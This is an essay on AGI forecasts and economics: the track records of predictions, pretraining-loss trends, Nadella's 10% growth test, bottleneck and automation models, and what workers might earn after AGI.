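Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first agents might join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". That autumn, the first results of the Remote Labor Index suggested that this was too early for most companies. He did much better in June 2025, when he wrote that 2026 would likely bring systems that could work out new insights. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in March 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away, so his forecast won't be due before 2030.

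Sceptics and cautious experts have a mixed record too. Brad Smith of Microsoft was right in November 2023 that AGI would not arrive within 12 months, although few people expected it to. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, predicted at the start of 2025 that agents would be hyped all year but stay unreliable outside narrow uses. He was mostly right. His predictions about mathematics have been less accurate. In 2022 he offered to bet that by 2029 no AI would be able to take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature and translate them into a form that a computer can check. AI systems now write very long proofs in this form, three years before the deadline. One could object that nobody has tested them on arbitrary proofs, but the bet would be risky today.

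Terence Tao, a leading mathematician who does not oppose AI, said in November 2024 that AI would probably be unable to solve FrontierMath's hardest problems for several years at least. Astra solved them less than two years later.

| Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Wrong overall; later true in leading labs |
| Altman: agents may change companies' output | End of 2025 | Too early for most companies |
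| Altman: AI likely finds new insights | 2026 | Right |
| *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | Wrong; about 75% in August |
| Smith: no AGI within 12 months | November 2024 | Right |
| Marcus: agents stay unreliable | End of 2025 | Mostly right |
| Superforecasters: 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold | End of 2025 | Far too low |
| Tao: FrontierMath resists for several years | About 2027 | Wrong |

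Mathematics moved faster in 2026 than almost anyone on either side had predicted. In September, OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem showed that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In October, its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, as they describe in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on December 5 that a model had disproved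 the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, a question about the possible shapes of four-dimensional space.

These results refute the claim that language models could only repeat what people already knew. They are weaker evidence about other cognitive work. A computer can check a proof, so a model can practice on millions of problems and learn from every failure, and nobody needs to argue over whether it succeeded. A company can't run a merger ten thousand times to see which advice was best. According to Newsroom America's summary, the central question is whether success on easily checked tasks carries over to less checkable ones.

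### What does falling pretraining loss show?

The newest evidence for rapid progress comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI's chief scientist argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that this loss, or log-perplexity, is the key to understanding progress in AI, because other methods mostly make use of the intelligence that pretraining creates.

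GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.91 means GPT-4 gave the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 40%. The model that started to produce groundbreaking mathematics had a loss of about 0.76, or a probability of about 47%. Small improvements in prediction can evidently accompany large changes in what a model can do.

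Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed OpenAI's figures for METR. OpenAI had tested 13 models on code from its own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February, roughly seven times as fast. The multiple depends on how one draws the trend lines, and Techkoll reports that METR's range is four to ten.

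The bend is sharp partly because so little had happened before it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although they are almost three years apart. People who said in 2024 that pretraining had hit a wall were therefore roughly right about OpenAI's base models. They were wrong if they concluded that AI would stop improving, because reasoning and other later training kept improving it, or if they thought the wall was permanent.

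A forum user called gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that the bend shows OpenAI catching up. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, and used computing power it had not been able to exploit. If so, the steep fall should flatten out. Anthropic's figures fit this explanation fairly well. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, perhaps because it had kept improving while OpenAI's stalled. The two companies used different data, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

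The measurement may also be unreliable. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can alter the score, and the set of unseen code was small. The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the bend could be an artifact, according to Mowshowitz, who doubts that it is.

Even a perfectly measured loss would be a poor guide to how close AGI is. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 had roughly the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on Epoch's index and GPT-4o only 127. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which models practice tasks and are rewarded for success. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply to OpenAI, points out that loss does not depend on that stage at all. Conversely, Techkoll reports that neither Epoch's index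 nor METR's own shows a bend in early 2026 to match the one in the loss. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long reasoning, which could raise test scores while the loss hardly changes.

OpenAI has nevertheless used its curve to make a forecast. It expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, and thinks AI could bring a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. At the recent pace, going from 0.76 to 0.69 takes between five and six months. It will be easy to check whether the loss falls that far, but OpenAI did not say which capabilities it expects, and nobody has a good record of guessing. As the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote of OpenAI's chart, "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". Using the loss to predict when office work will be automated would require knowing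 whether a lower loss is what an AI lacks to run an accountant's practice and, if so, what loss it needs.

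## Is 10% economic growth a fair test of AGI?

Satya Nadella proposed measuring the economy rather than AI systems. Measures of AI systems, such as benchmarks, time horizons and pretraining loss, don't show how soon AI will run an accountant's practice. Several years of 10% growth would be strong evidence that AI had transformed the economy, because the world economy has never grown that fast for long. Slower growth is only weak evidence that AGI doesn't exist, because even a very capable AI could take decades to raise world output.

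### What exactly is the test?

Two of the growth figures Nadella gave Patel, 5% after inflation for rich countries and 10% for the world, are very different tests. Rich countries produce roughly half of the world's output, so if they grew by 5%, the other countries would have to grow by about 15% for the world to reach 10%.

Nadella also said that the developed world's growth of about 2% would be zero after inflation. That was a mistake, because the 2% that economists usually quote is already adjusted for inflation. A fair test has to use growth after inflation. US consumer prices rose by 3.8% in the year to October 2026, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). At that rate, the dollar value of output can rise by 6% while the country makes only about 2% more.

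The comparison with the Industrial Revolution is also misleading, because growth in that period would not have met Nadella's 10% test. Britain's economy grew by only about 2% a year in the early nineteenth century, which was fast for the time.

Patel replied that 10% growth "really depends on getting something like AGI working". He put the world economy at about $100 trillion a year, with about $60 trillion of that going to wages, and argued that growth on this scale would require automating or supplementing much of that labor. The arithmetic supports him. After six years of 10% growth, the world would produce about $58 trillion a year more than after six years of 3% growth, nearly as much as it now pays in wages.

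If Patel is right, the world can't pass Nadella's test without something close to AGI. That doesn't mean AGI would produce 10% growth. A single country can grow that fast without AGI, as China did for about three decades, largely by adopting technology that richer countries already had. The world as a whole has no richer economy to copy, so Nadella was right to apply the test to it.

### How fast are economies growing now?

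The world economy has grown by about 3% a year in recent decades, so it would have to grow more than three times as fast to reach 10%. The US growth figures for 2026 are better than usual but still far from 10%.

| US measure, after inflation | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| GDP, second quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| GDP, third quarter of 2026 | 4.3% |
| Output per hour, third quarter of 2026 | 4.9% |
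| Output per hour, year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Output per hour, average since late 2019 | 2.3% |
| Output per hour, average from 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| Output per hour, average since 1947 | 2.2% |

The GDP figures come from Brown and the rest from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on December 8. Output per hour, or labor productivity, is the more relevant measure, because AI that did people's work would let firms produce more with the same hours of labor. In the third quarter, output grew quickly while hours did not rise.

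One good quarter is weak evidence, though. The Bureau first estimated productivity growth for that quarter at 3.6%, then raised it to 4.9% a month later. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) reported an estimate of 2.9% for fourth-quarter GDP growth. Yearly productivity growth is also close to its average since 1947. Average growth since 2019 is well above that of the previous business cycle, but AI can't explain all of the improvement, because ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022.

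AI can raise GDP both when companies build data centers and when companies produce more by using AI. Only the second kind of growth is evidence that AI can do people's work, because data center construction counts toward GDP even if the data centers turn out to be useless.

Spending on data centers and their equipment has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of US GDP. Jason Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, used a Federal Reserve model in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) and estimated that the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3% in total since mid-2024. The accompanying stock market boom, which encourages people to spend, brought the total to about 0.6%, or roughly a quarter of a percentage point of growth a year.

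The effect is small mainly because about three-quarters of the extra investment is spent on imports. When an American company buys a server from Taiwan, GDP counts the purchase as investment but subtracts it as an import. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) reaches a similar result from the national accounts for the third quarter, when AI-related investment and AI-related imports were about equal. Interest rates also rise in Furman's model, discouraging other investment such as housing.

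Other estimates are higher. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, thinks AI investment added about 1.3 percentage points to recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). Even that would leave U.S. growth far below 10%, and an investment boom can't keep adding to growth unless spending rises every year. Furman estimates that if the boom ended and AI stocks lost their gains, growth would fall by about half a percentage point the following year.

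Economists find it harder to see productivity gains from using AI. Furman thinks there are small signs of them "if you squint". Federal Reserve economists are more doubtful. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the recent improvement mostly has older causes. They note that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, but they expect its effects to become large and lasting.

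*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), another Fed study, sorted industries by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity grew faster in exposed industries, such as finance and information, than in others, but it had done so before AI as well. If AI were making a large difference, the gap should have widened.

Both Fed papers predate the data for the third quarter of 2026. In the Bureau's new figures for that quarter, productivity at nonfinancial corporations was 5% higher than a year before, while manufacturing productivity had fallen slightly. The 5% rise might be an early effect of AI or ordinary variation. It is difficult to tell because the national accounts don't identify AI separately. Highfill and Samuels (2026) therefore had to estimate AI's effects indirectly in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*. In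 their main model, AI appeared to raise productivity, but the result was less robust under other assumptions.

### How bottlenecks slow growth

Even if every firm used AI as well as possible, bottleneck tasks, such as the accountant's final review and signature, could keep growth lower than expected. Suppose you drive two equal stretches of road at 60 km/h. If the first stretch took no time, your average speed for the whole trip would only double, to 120 km/h, because you would still have to drive the second stretch.

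Your average speed here is a harmonic mean, and economists can treat output in the same way. Imagine an economy with ten equally important tasks, in which people produce an amount *y* of each:

Output = 10 / (1/y₁ + 1/y₂ + … + 1/y₁₀)

If every *y* is 1, output is 10/10, or 1. If AI then does five of the tasks for free and without limit, their terms fall to zero, and output becomes 10/5, or 2. If the people who used to do those five tasks all move to the other five, they double the amount produced there. Each remaining term falls to 1/2, and output becomes 10/2.5, or 4.

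| What people do | Rise in output | Growth if it takes 10 years | Growth if it takes 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in their old tasks | Doubles | 7.2% a year | 2.8% a year |
| All move to the remaining tasks | Quadruples | 14.9% a year | 5.7% a year |

This growth would come on top of the world economy's usual growth. If that stayed at 3% a year, a doubling over ten years would raise total growth to just over 10%, enough to pass Nadella's test. The same doubling over 25 years would raise it to about 6% and fail the test, even though the AI was equally capable. Growth would also return to 3% once AI had taken over its half of the tasks, unless AI learned to do more of them or helped people invent things faster.

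The truth probably lies between the two rows. Some people could change jobs quickly, but an accountant can't become a nurse in a week, and some people might not find other work at all.

The harmonic mean is one case of a more general model. Economists describe how easily one task can make up for a shortage of another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. A value of 0 means not at all, and the harmonic mean corresponds to 0.5. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, show that if AI did a set of tasks for free and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

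(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where *s* is those tasks' share of the economy's costs. They apply this to cognitive labor, which they put at about a third of GDP. The results depend heavily on σ:

| σ | Output after AI does all cognitive labor | Growth if it takes 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.14 times as high | 1.3% a year |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times as high | 4.1% a year |
| 0.75 | 3.38 times as high | 13% a year |

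Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, at which output rises by just under a fifth. On this calculation, even an AGI that did all cognitive labor would fail the growth test. But the formula doesn't allow for displaced workers moving to other tasks or AI making discoveries, both of which could raise growth.

### What do economists' models predict?

Jones and Tonetti add discoveries in a second model, in which automation leads to new ideas and new ideas lead to more automation. They base it on US history since 1950. They estimate that over that period machines improved at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If AI continues that pattern, growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that scenario, income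 becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

Infinite income is impossible, so this is a sign that the model stops working before then. The fast version also starts at 4.2% growth, about twice the usual American rate, so its forecast for 2030 already looks too early.

Charles Jones's favorite evidence for bottlenecks is the history of computing. Computers have become about 100 million times more powerful since the early 1970s, but their users are not 100 million times more productive (Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist, *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones adds that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person must still decide which matrix to invert.

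That example fits computers better than AGI. Choosing the matrix is cognitive work, and an AI that couldn't do it would not be AGI. Past computers left most tasks to people because they could do only what programmers had spelled out. The historical data may therefore be a poor guide to a machine that can take on new tasks by itself. The data are also rough, since Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks firms had automated, a step they call "heroic".

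Their historical evidence also gives optimists some support. They estimate that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, the private business sector would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labor and capital used to produce it. If automation has driven most growth, much faster automation should produce much faster growth.

The economist Daron Acemoglu published a much lower estimate in 2024. Jones and Tonetti report that he expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over a decade. He multiplies the share of work that AI affects by the savings on that work. For example, if AI made 5% of the economy's work 15% cheaper, productivity would rise by 0.75% in ten years, or less than 0.1% a year. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a study of AI and research, gives the usual reasons for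 choosing low numbers. Firms can profitably automate only some tasks, and most evidence of savings comes from tasks that are easy for AI.

Aghion and Bunel used much the same method with different numbers and got 0.7 percentage points a year. Acemoglu's estimate, which was not a forecast of AGI's effects, was reasonable for the chatbots of 2024. It is hard to defend for the AI of late 2026, which can complete about 41% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

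In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) ask what would happen if AI could replace human labor almost everywhere. Today a richer economy can buy more machines but can't quickly produce more workers. If AI systems could do the workers' jobs, the economy could build more of those systems instead. Their output would pay for still more AI, and some of them would do research that makes the rest more productive. Growth would then accelerate, perhaps to ten times its present rate. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this plausible but don't think anyone should be confident of it.

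They accept that bottlenecks could hold growth down while AI is taking over the easier tasks, but the last bottlenecks disappear when AI takes over the last tasks. They find it difficult to construct a scenario in which AI automates everything and growth doesn't explode. The effects would be spread out enough to avoid an explosion only if the hardest tasks needed vastly more computing power or data than the easiest.

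| Forecast | What it predicts | When growth reaches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | AI adds under 0.1 points a year for a decade | Not within the decade |
| Aghion and Bunel | AI adds 0.7 points a year for a decade | Not within the decade |
| Jones and Tonetti, history continues | 2.5% growth by 2075 | Not before 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, everything improves like computers | Nearly 10% growth by 2040 | About 2040 |
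| Erdil and Besiroglu | Growth may rise tenfold if AI replaces labor broadly | No date |

Bloggers who follow AI closely often expect faster growth. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because it expects automation to come sooner than Jones assumes. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes such disagreements largely to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Economists see tasks that will hold up the rest, while optimists expect AI to learn those tasks too. The bottleneck model can't settle this, because whoever uses it has to decide in advance which tasks AI will never do.

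### Process change, liability and cost

The models mostly assume that firms use AI as soon as it is worth using. Nadella named three reasons firms might wait, and the delays would differ greatly in length.

He expected changes to work processes to be the hardest. He compared them to lean manufacturing, in which factories examined every step of production to remove waste, and said managers would have to do the same for office work. That takes time because speeding up one step may achieve nothing. If a programmer writes code twice as fast but the code waits a week for a security review, customers still wait that week. Soto and colleagues suggest this as one reason AI makes individuals faster in experiments while national productivity hardly moves. In Senate testimony, Rinehart (2026) likewise stressed that firms need to make other investments before faster tasks raise output.

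Nadella called the law perhaps the "biggest rate limiter" on AI's power, since a human has to be responsible for what an AI does. But the law often makes companies pay for mistakes without forbidding the work. Suppose an AI drafts contracts and one in a thousand contains an error that costs $50,000. The expected damage is $50 per contract, so a firm that saves $400 on each could pay for insurance and still save money. Companies already accept similar liability for their employees and software.

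Liability is a much bigger obstacle where the law requires a licensed person to sign, as it does for many medical and auditing decisions, or where nobody can estimate the potential damage. Growth models tend to leave out this obstacle. *GATE* (2025), a detailed model of AI automation, includes bottlenecks between tasks but not rules that could reserve lawyers' or judges' work for humans.

A firm that accepts liability will also want somebody to check the AI's work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of this checking limits growth more than the cost of automation does. Checking is a real problem with today's AI. Even an automated judge often missed its mistakes on freelance projects. The problem would matter less if the AI made fewer mistakes than the person checking it.

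Nadella's third reason for delay is cost. In February 2025 Patel doubted that it mattered, because AI was already so cheap that he would rather pay 100 times as much for a smarter model. Nadella answered that AI had to become both better and cheaper. He said Microsoft had sold few database servers in India, but its cloud business there became far larger once customers could pay for only what they used. This is a good reply, because Patel was considering his own needs rather than those of a clinic in a poor country.

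Cost will probably cause the shortest delay. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods make models three times as efficient every year. Fable 5.2 at its highest setting cost about $45 per programming task. At the estimated rate of improvement, a task that costs $45 today would cost less than $2 in three years. Shortages could slow the decline, and memory chip prices have risen sharply. But reorganizing a firm may take much longer than waiting a few years for AI to get cheaper.

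### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the fullest case for slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to remain a tool that people can control and to change the economy over decades. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

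They separate inventing new AI methods from developing useful products, and both from adoption by people and organizations. Rapid progress at the first stage doesn't guarantee rapid progress at the others. Adoption should be slower for riskier uses. A laboratory can test a new model in an afternoon, but a hospital that uses one to make decisions about patients has to find out how it fails, train its staff and satisfy regulators.

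Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Factory owners first replaced a large steam engine with a large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something similar with AI, and they think more and more human work will consist of directing and supervising it. That is close to Nadella's view that people will move on to new cognitive labor.

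The Fed's evidence of light use in most firms fits their account. Critics have three replies.

According to Fruits and Stout (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, AI use spread faster at first than personal computers or the internet did, with nearly 40% of American adults under 65 using AI tools by late 2024. However, someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as a user. Individuals can start using AI in minutes, which is little evidence of how quickly a bank can reorganize.

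A better reply is that AI can help with the reorganization, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory. Old software is one reason companies are slow to change, and AI agents have already rewritten very large programs in days or months. Entrepreneurs can also use AI to start new firms that have no old procedures to replace. Neither helps much where the delay comes from regulators or from customers who don't trust AI.

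Patel made the third reply in December 2025, arguing that blaming slow adoption is mostly an excuse for what AI can't yet do. Companies hire people all the time without reorganizing. If an AI could do everything an employee does on a computer, a company could put it to work by giving it an account and a manager. It would be easier to hire than a person, because it could read all the company's documents in minutes and the company could copy it once it had learned the job.

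This argument is strong for AGI in Patel's strict sense, though liability and licensing would still cause delays. It is weaker for AI that can do 80% of a job, because a firm must rearrange the work so that people do the other 20%. So Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about the AI of 2026, but their history of electricity may not apply to an AI that fits into an existing job as a person does.

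### How much would slow growth prove?

Slow growth is stronger evidence against AGI if Patel is right about adoption than if Narayanan and Kapoor are. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a company has built AGI. Suppose also that the chance of 10% growth within five years is 20% with AGI and 1% without it. Your estimate that the company has built AGI should then rise to about 95% if the growth comes, but fall only to about 45% if it doesn't. If you agree with Patel and put the chance of that growth with AGI at 70%, five years without such growth should lower your estimate to about 23%.

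GDP could also miss part of what AI does. If AI cut the price of a tax return from $500 to $20, accountants' revenue might fall even while more people got help with their taxes. Statisticians would record this as growth only if they measured the price drop correctly, which Soto and colleagues warn is hard in services.

The test's other weakness is that it would detect AGI late. Suppose a company builds AGI in January 2028, and firms need five years to adopt it widely enough for the world economy to grow at 10% a year. That growth would have to continue for two more years before anyone could call it sustained, so the test would not be met until 2035. A government that waited until then to prepare its schools, courts and unemployment insurance would start seven years after AGI arrived.

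Governments that want an earlier warning could watch whether productivity grows faster in the industries most exposed to AI than in other industries, as Soto and colleagues propose. A firm that rebuilt its work around AI and then served twice as many customers with the same staff and no loss of quality would also show what AI can do, years before AI affected world GDP.

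## If AI does today's cognitive work, will new work remain for people?

Nadella's growth test doesn't show what would happen to workers, because an economy could grow by 10% a year with everybody employed or hardly anybody. He expects workers to move on to new kinds of cognitive labor. New kinds of work have appeared in every decade since 1940, which supports part of his view, but an AGI, unlike earlier machines, could learn the new work too.

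### Nadella's argument and the horses

Nadella's argument in the February 2025 interview has three premises:

1. The stock of cognitive labor is not fixed.
2. When a tool takes over one level of it, people move up to a higher level, as in his email example.
3. If AI reaches the second level, "there will be a third thing".

He concluded that there is no reason to worry about all cognitive labor going away. This depends on a fourth premise he did not state, that people will be better or cheaper than AI at the new level for long enough to make careers of it. If AI can do the new work as well, that premise could be false even if the first three are true.

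Patel replied by comparing people to horses, which are still useful on terrain where a car can't go, but which nobody employs by the millions. He asked whether the same could happen to people. The comparison is better than it first looks, because machines created work for horses for a long time. In the nineteenth century railroads needed horses to carry goods to and from the stations, and the number of horses in the United States rose as the railroads spread. Anyone judging by that record in 1900 would have expected new work for horses to keep appearing. Then trucks and tractors took over the hauling. The number of horses and mules in the country fell from a peak of roughly 25 million to about three million by 1960.

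Unlike horses, which offered little besides pulling and carrying, people can learn work that nobody has thought of yet. They also vote, own property and can choose to buy from each other. Nadella answered that AI would replace people only "in one very narrow dimension". He said that society has valued what we now call cognitive labor for only about 200 years, and that powerful machines need not take away everything else people can do. Earlier in the interview, he had told Patel that "what is today considered high-value human labor may be a commodity", and that people may come to value other work more, such as helping a patient with physical therapy.

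In this second argument, unlike the first, AI might take over cognitive labor, but other kinds of work would replace it. An accountant moves up to a harder cognitive job if the first argument is right, but may have to retrain as a physical therapist if only the second is.

### New kinds of work since 1940

The best evidence for Nadella's first premise comes from job titles. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) estimates that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that the Census Bureau had added to its index since 1940.

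People describe their jobs in their own words on census forms, and Census Bureau staff look up each description in an index of about 30,000 occupational titles. When staff keep seeing a job that isn't in the index, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. The Bureau added "airplane designer" to the 1950 edition, "mental-health counselor" in 1970 and "cybersecurity analyst" in 2018. Autor and colleagues compared each edition with the one before and discarded titles that only reworded old ones. "Software applications developer" didn't count as new because "software developer" was already in the index.

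The 60% is approximate, because the Bureau doesn't record how many people hold each title. The researchers assumed that if 60 of the 100 titles within an occupation were new, 60% of its workers had new jobs. The estimates range from 46% in production jobs to 74% among professionals. Some of the work was also older than its title. The Bureau added "sommelier" only in 2010, but restaurants employed people to choose wine long before that.

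Nadella's second premise, that taking over one level of work creates the next, has less support. Autor and colleagues compared the text of American patents from 1920 to 2018 with descriptions of occupations. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers did, as a mail-processing machine does, and as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produced, such as a method for strengthening fingernails, which gave nail technicians something new to sell. New job titles appeared where there was more augmentation and where demand for an occupation's products grew. Automation did not lead to new titles, and it reduced employment in the occupations it affected. It may have helped indirectly by making goods cheaper, leaving people more money to spend on other things.

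The trend since 1980 is less encouraging. Automation has reduced demand for labor more than it did before, while augmentation has not increased demand any more than it used to, though the researchers warn that their measures are too rough to settle this. Before 1980, many of the new jobs were middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since then, most have been in well-paid professions or, for people without a college education, in low-paid services.

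None of this history includes a machine that could also learn the new jobs. The machines that took over mail sorting couldn't then learn drama therapy. With AI, how fast it learns new jobs matters as much as how many appear. Suppose a million jobs of new kinds appear every year. If machines need 40 years to learn each kind, people hold 40 million of them at any time. If AI needs two years, people hold two million. There would always be a third thing, as Nadella says, but far fewer people would be doing it.

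### Is there a hardest task?

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) built an economic model that makes the dispute between Nadella and Patel precise. They divide all work into very small tasks and rank these by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Adding two numbers takes a single operation, while walking over rough ground takes an enormous number, although people find it easy. As computing improves, machines take over increasingly complex tasks. The eventual outcome depends on whether there is a limit to how complex tasks can be.

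- If there is a hardest task, machines eventually reach it and can do everything. Wages then fall until a worker earns no more than a machine that does the same work. The case for this view is that the human brain can do only a finite amount of computing.
- If there is no hardest task, some work always remains beyond the machines. Wages can rise forever, as long as enough of it remains.

Nadella assumes the second case, since he describes endless levels of cognitive labor with AI always at least one level behind. New job titles can't show that he is right. Korinek and Suh give the example of prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI. The job was new, but it involves deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result, judging it and perhaps trying again, all of which people did before. In their view, new jobs are new combinations of old small tasks, so the list of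 jobs could grow forever even if the set of things a brain can do stayed fixed.

Combining the small tasks may be harder for AI than doing each one, though. Epoch's staff found that AI could meet many of the separate requirements of their work but not their standard for the whole. That supports Nadella for now, but people also combine tasks using finite brains, so AI's current difficulty is no reason to expect an endless supply of new work for people.

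Wages could fall before machines can do everything, because they depend on a race between automation and investment. Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, L the number of workers, and K the amount of capital, such as computers and factories, in units that can each do as much as one worker. People earn more than machines as long as

K / L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

The right-hand side is 1 when machines can do half of all tasks and 9 when they can do 90%. Once it exceeds the amount of capital per worker, there are too many people for the tasks that only people can do, so some people have to compete with machines and everyone's wage falls to the machines' level. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten units of capital per worker, wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before the share reaches 91%. Rising wages today are therefore poor evidence that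 wages will keep rising.

They also simulated four possible futures:

| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year but never run out | Rise by about 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | Run out after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| AGI in 5 years | Run out after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Shrink very fast at first but never run out | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

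The last row shows that even an endless supply of tasks does not keep wages rising if AI automates them too fast. With the numbers in these simulations, wages keep rising in the long run only if machines take over less than 18% of the remaining tasks each year. At 1% a year, wages grow by 2%. At 9% they grow by 18%, because people benefit from all the extra output, but at 15% they grow by only 6%. The exact figures depend on simple assumptions about saving and investment. When Korinek and Suh add scarce land or minerals to the model, wages eventually fall even under business as usual.

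Law and custom could create an endless supply of human work even if the brain's limits don't. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society reserves for people although machines could do it, such as that of priests and judges. Enough of these jobs would keep wages rising after AGI. Liability, which Nadella raises, could have the same effect if the law kept requiring a human signature. But people would then have work because society chose to keep it for them, rather than because AI was always one level behind.

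### What would people earn after AGI?

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI can do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and asks what people would earn. Work is a "bottleneck" in his terms if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with producing energy and advancing science. Other work, such as hospitality and live performance, is supplementary. He concludes that AI would eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while people might keep some supplementary work to themselves.

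People would still earn wages, because computing power is scarce and their work would save some of it. But no employer would pay a person more than it costs to have a computer do the same job. If the computing needed to replace an accountant cost $30,000 a year, an accountant could earn at most $30,000. Output would keep growing as the economy built more computers, but this ceiling on wages would eventually stop rising. Suppose the world economy grew from $100 trillion to $1,000 trillion a year and total wages rose from $60 trillion to $70 trillion. Workers as a group would be better off, but their share of income would fall from 60% to 7%. In Restrepo's model, that share eventually approaches zero.

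The share of American income that goes to owners of capital is already rising, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). But it was rising long before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the only cause.

Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high after AGI as before it, because otherwise a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce and earn their old wages. Wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, but this is consistent with Restrepo's result because the two models have different starting points. In Restrepo's model, workers start without computers and there are no other machines, so his guarantee covers only what people could earn by themselves. In Korinek and Suh's model, machines already do about 61% of tasks at the start, which makes human labor scarce and well paid. With their numbers, full automation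 cuts the wage to a little over a third of its starting level, exactly what people would have earned without any machines.

The guarantee is less comforting than it sounds because today's workers already have machines. It also applies to workers as a group, so some could lose badly. It can fail if workers have to compete with AI for land or energy.

Some people hope that comparative advantage, an old principle of trade, will protect workers. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, describe the idea by comparing people to ants. Even a vastly superior AI might gain from trading with us, because whatever it does for itself uses resources it could have put toward something else. Suppose an AI can draft 100 contracts or hold 20 interviews with an hour of computing, while a person can draft one contract or hold one interview in an hour. For each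 interview, the AI gives up five contracts but the person gives up only one, so the person should hold the interviews.

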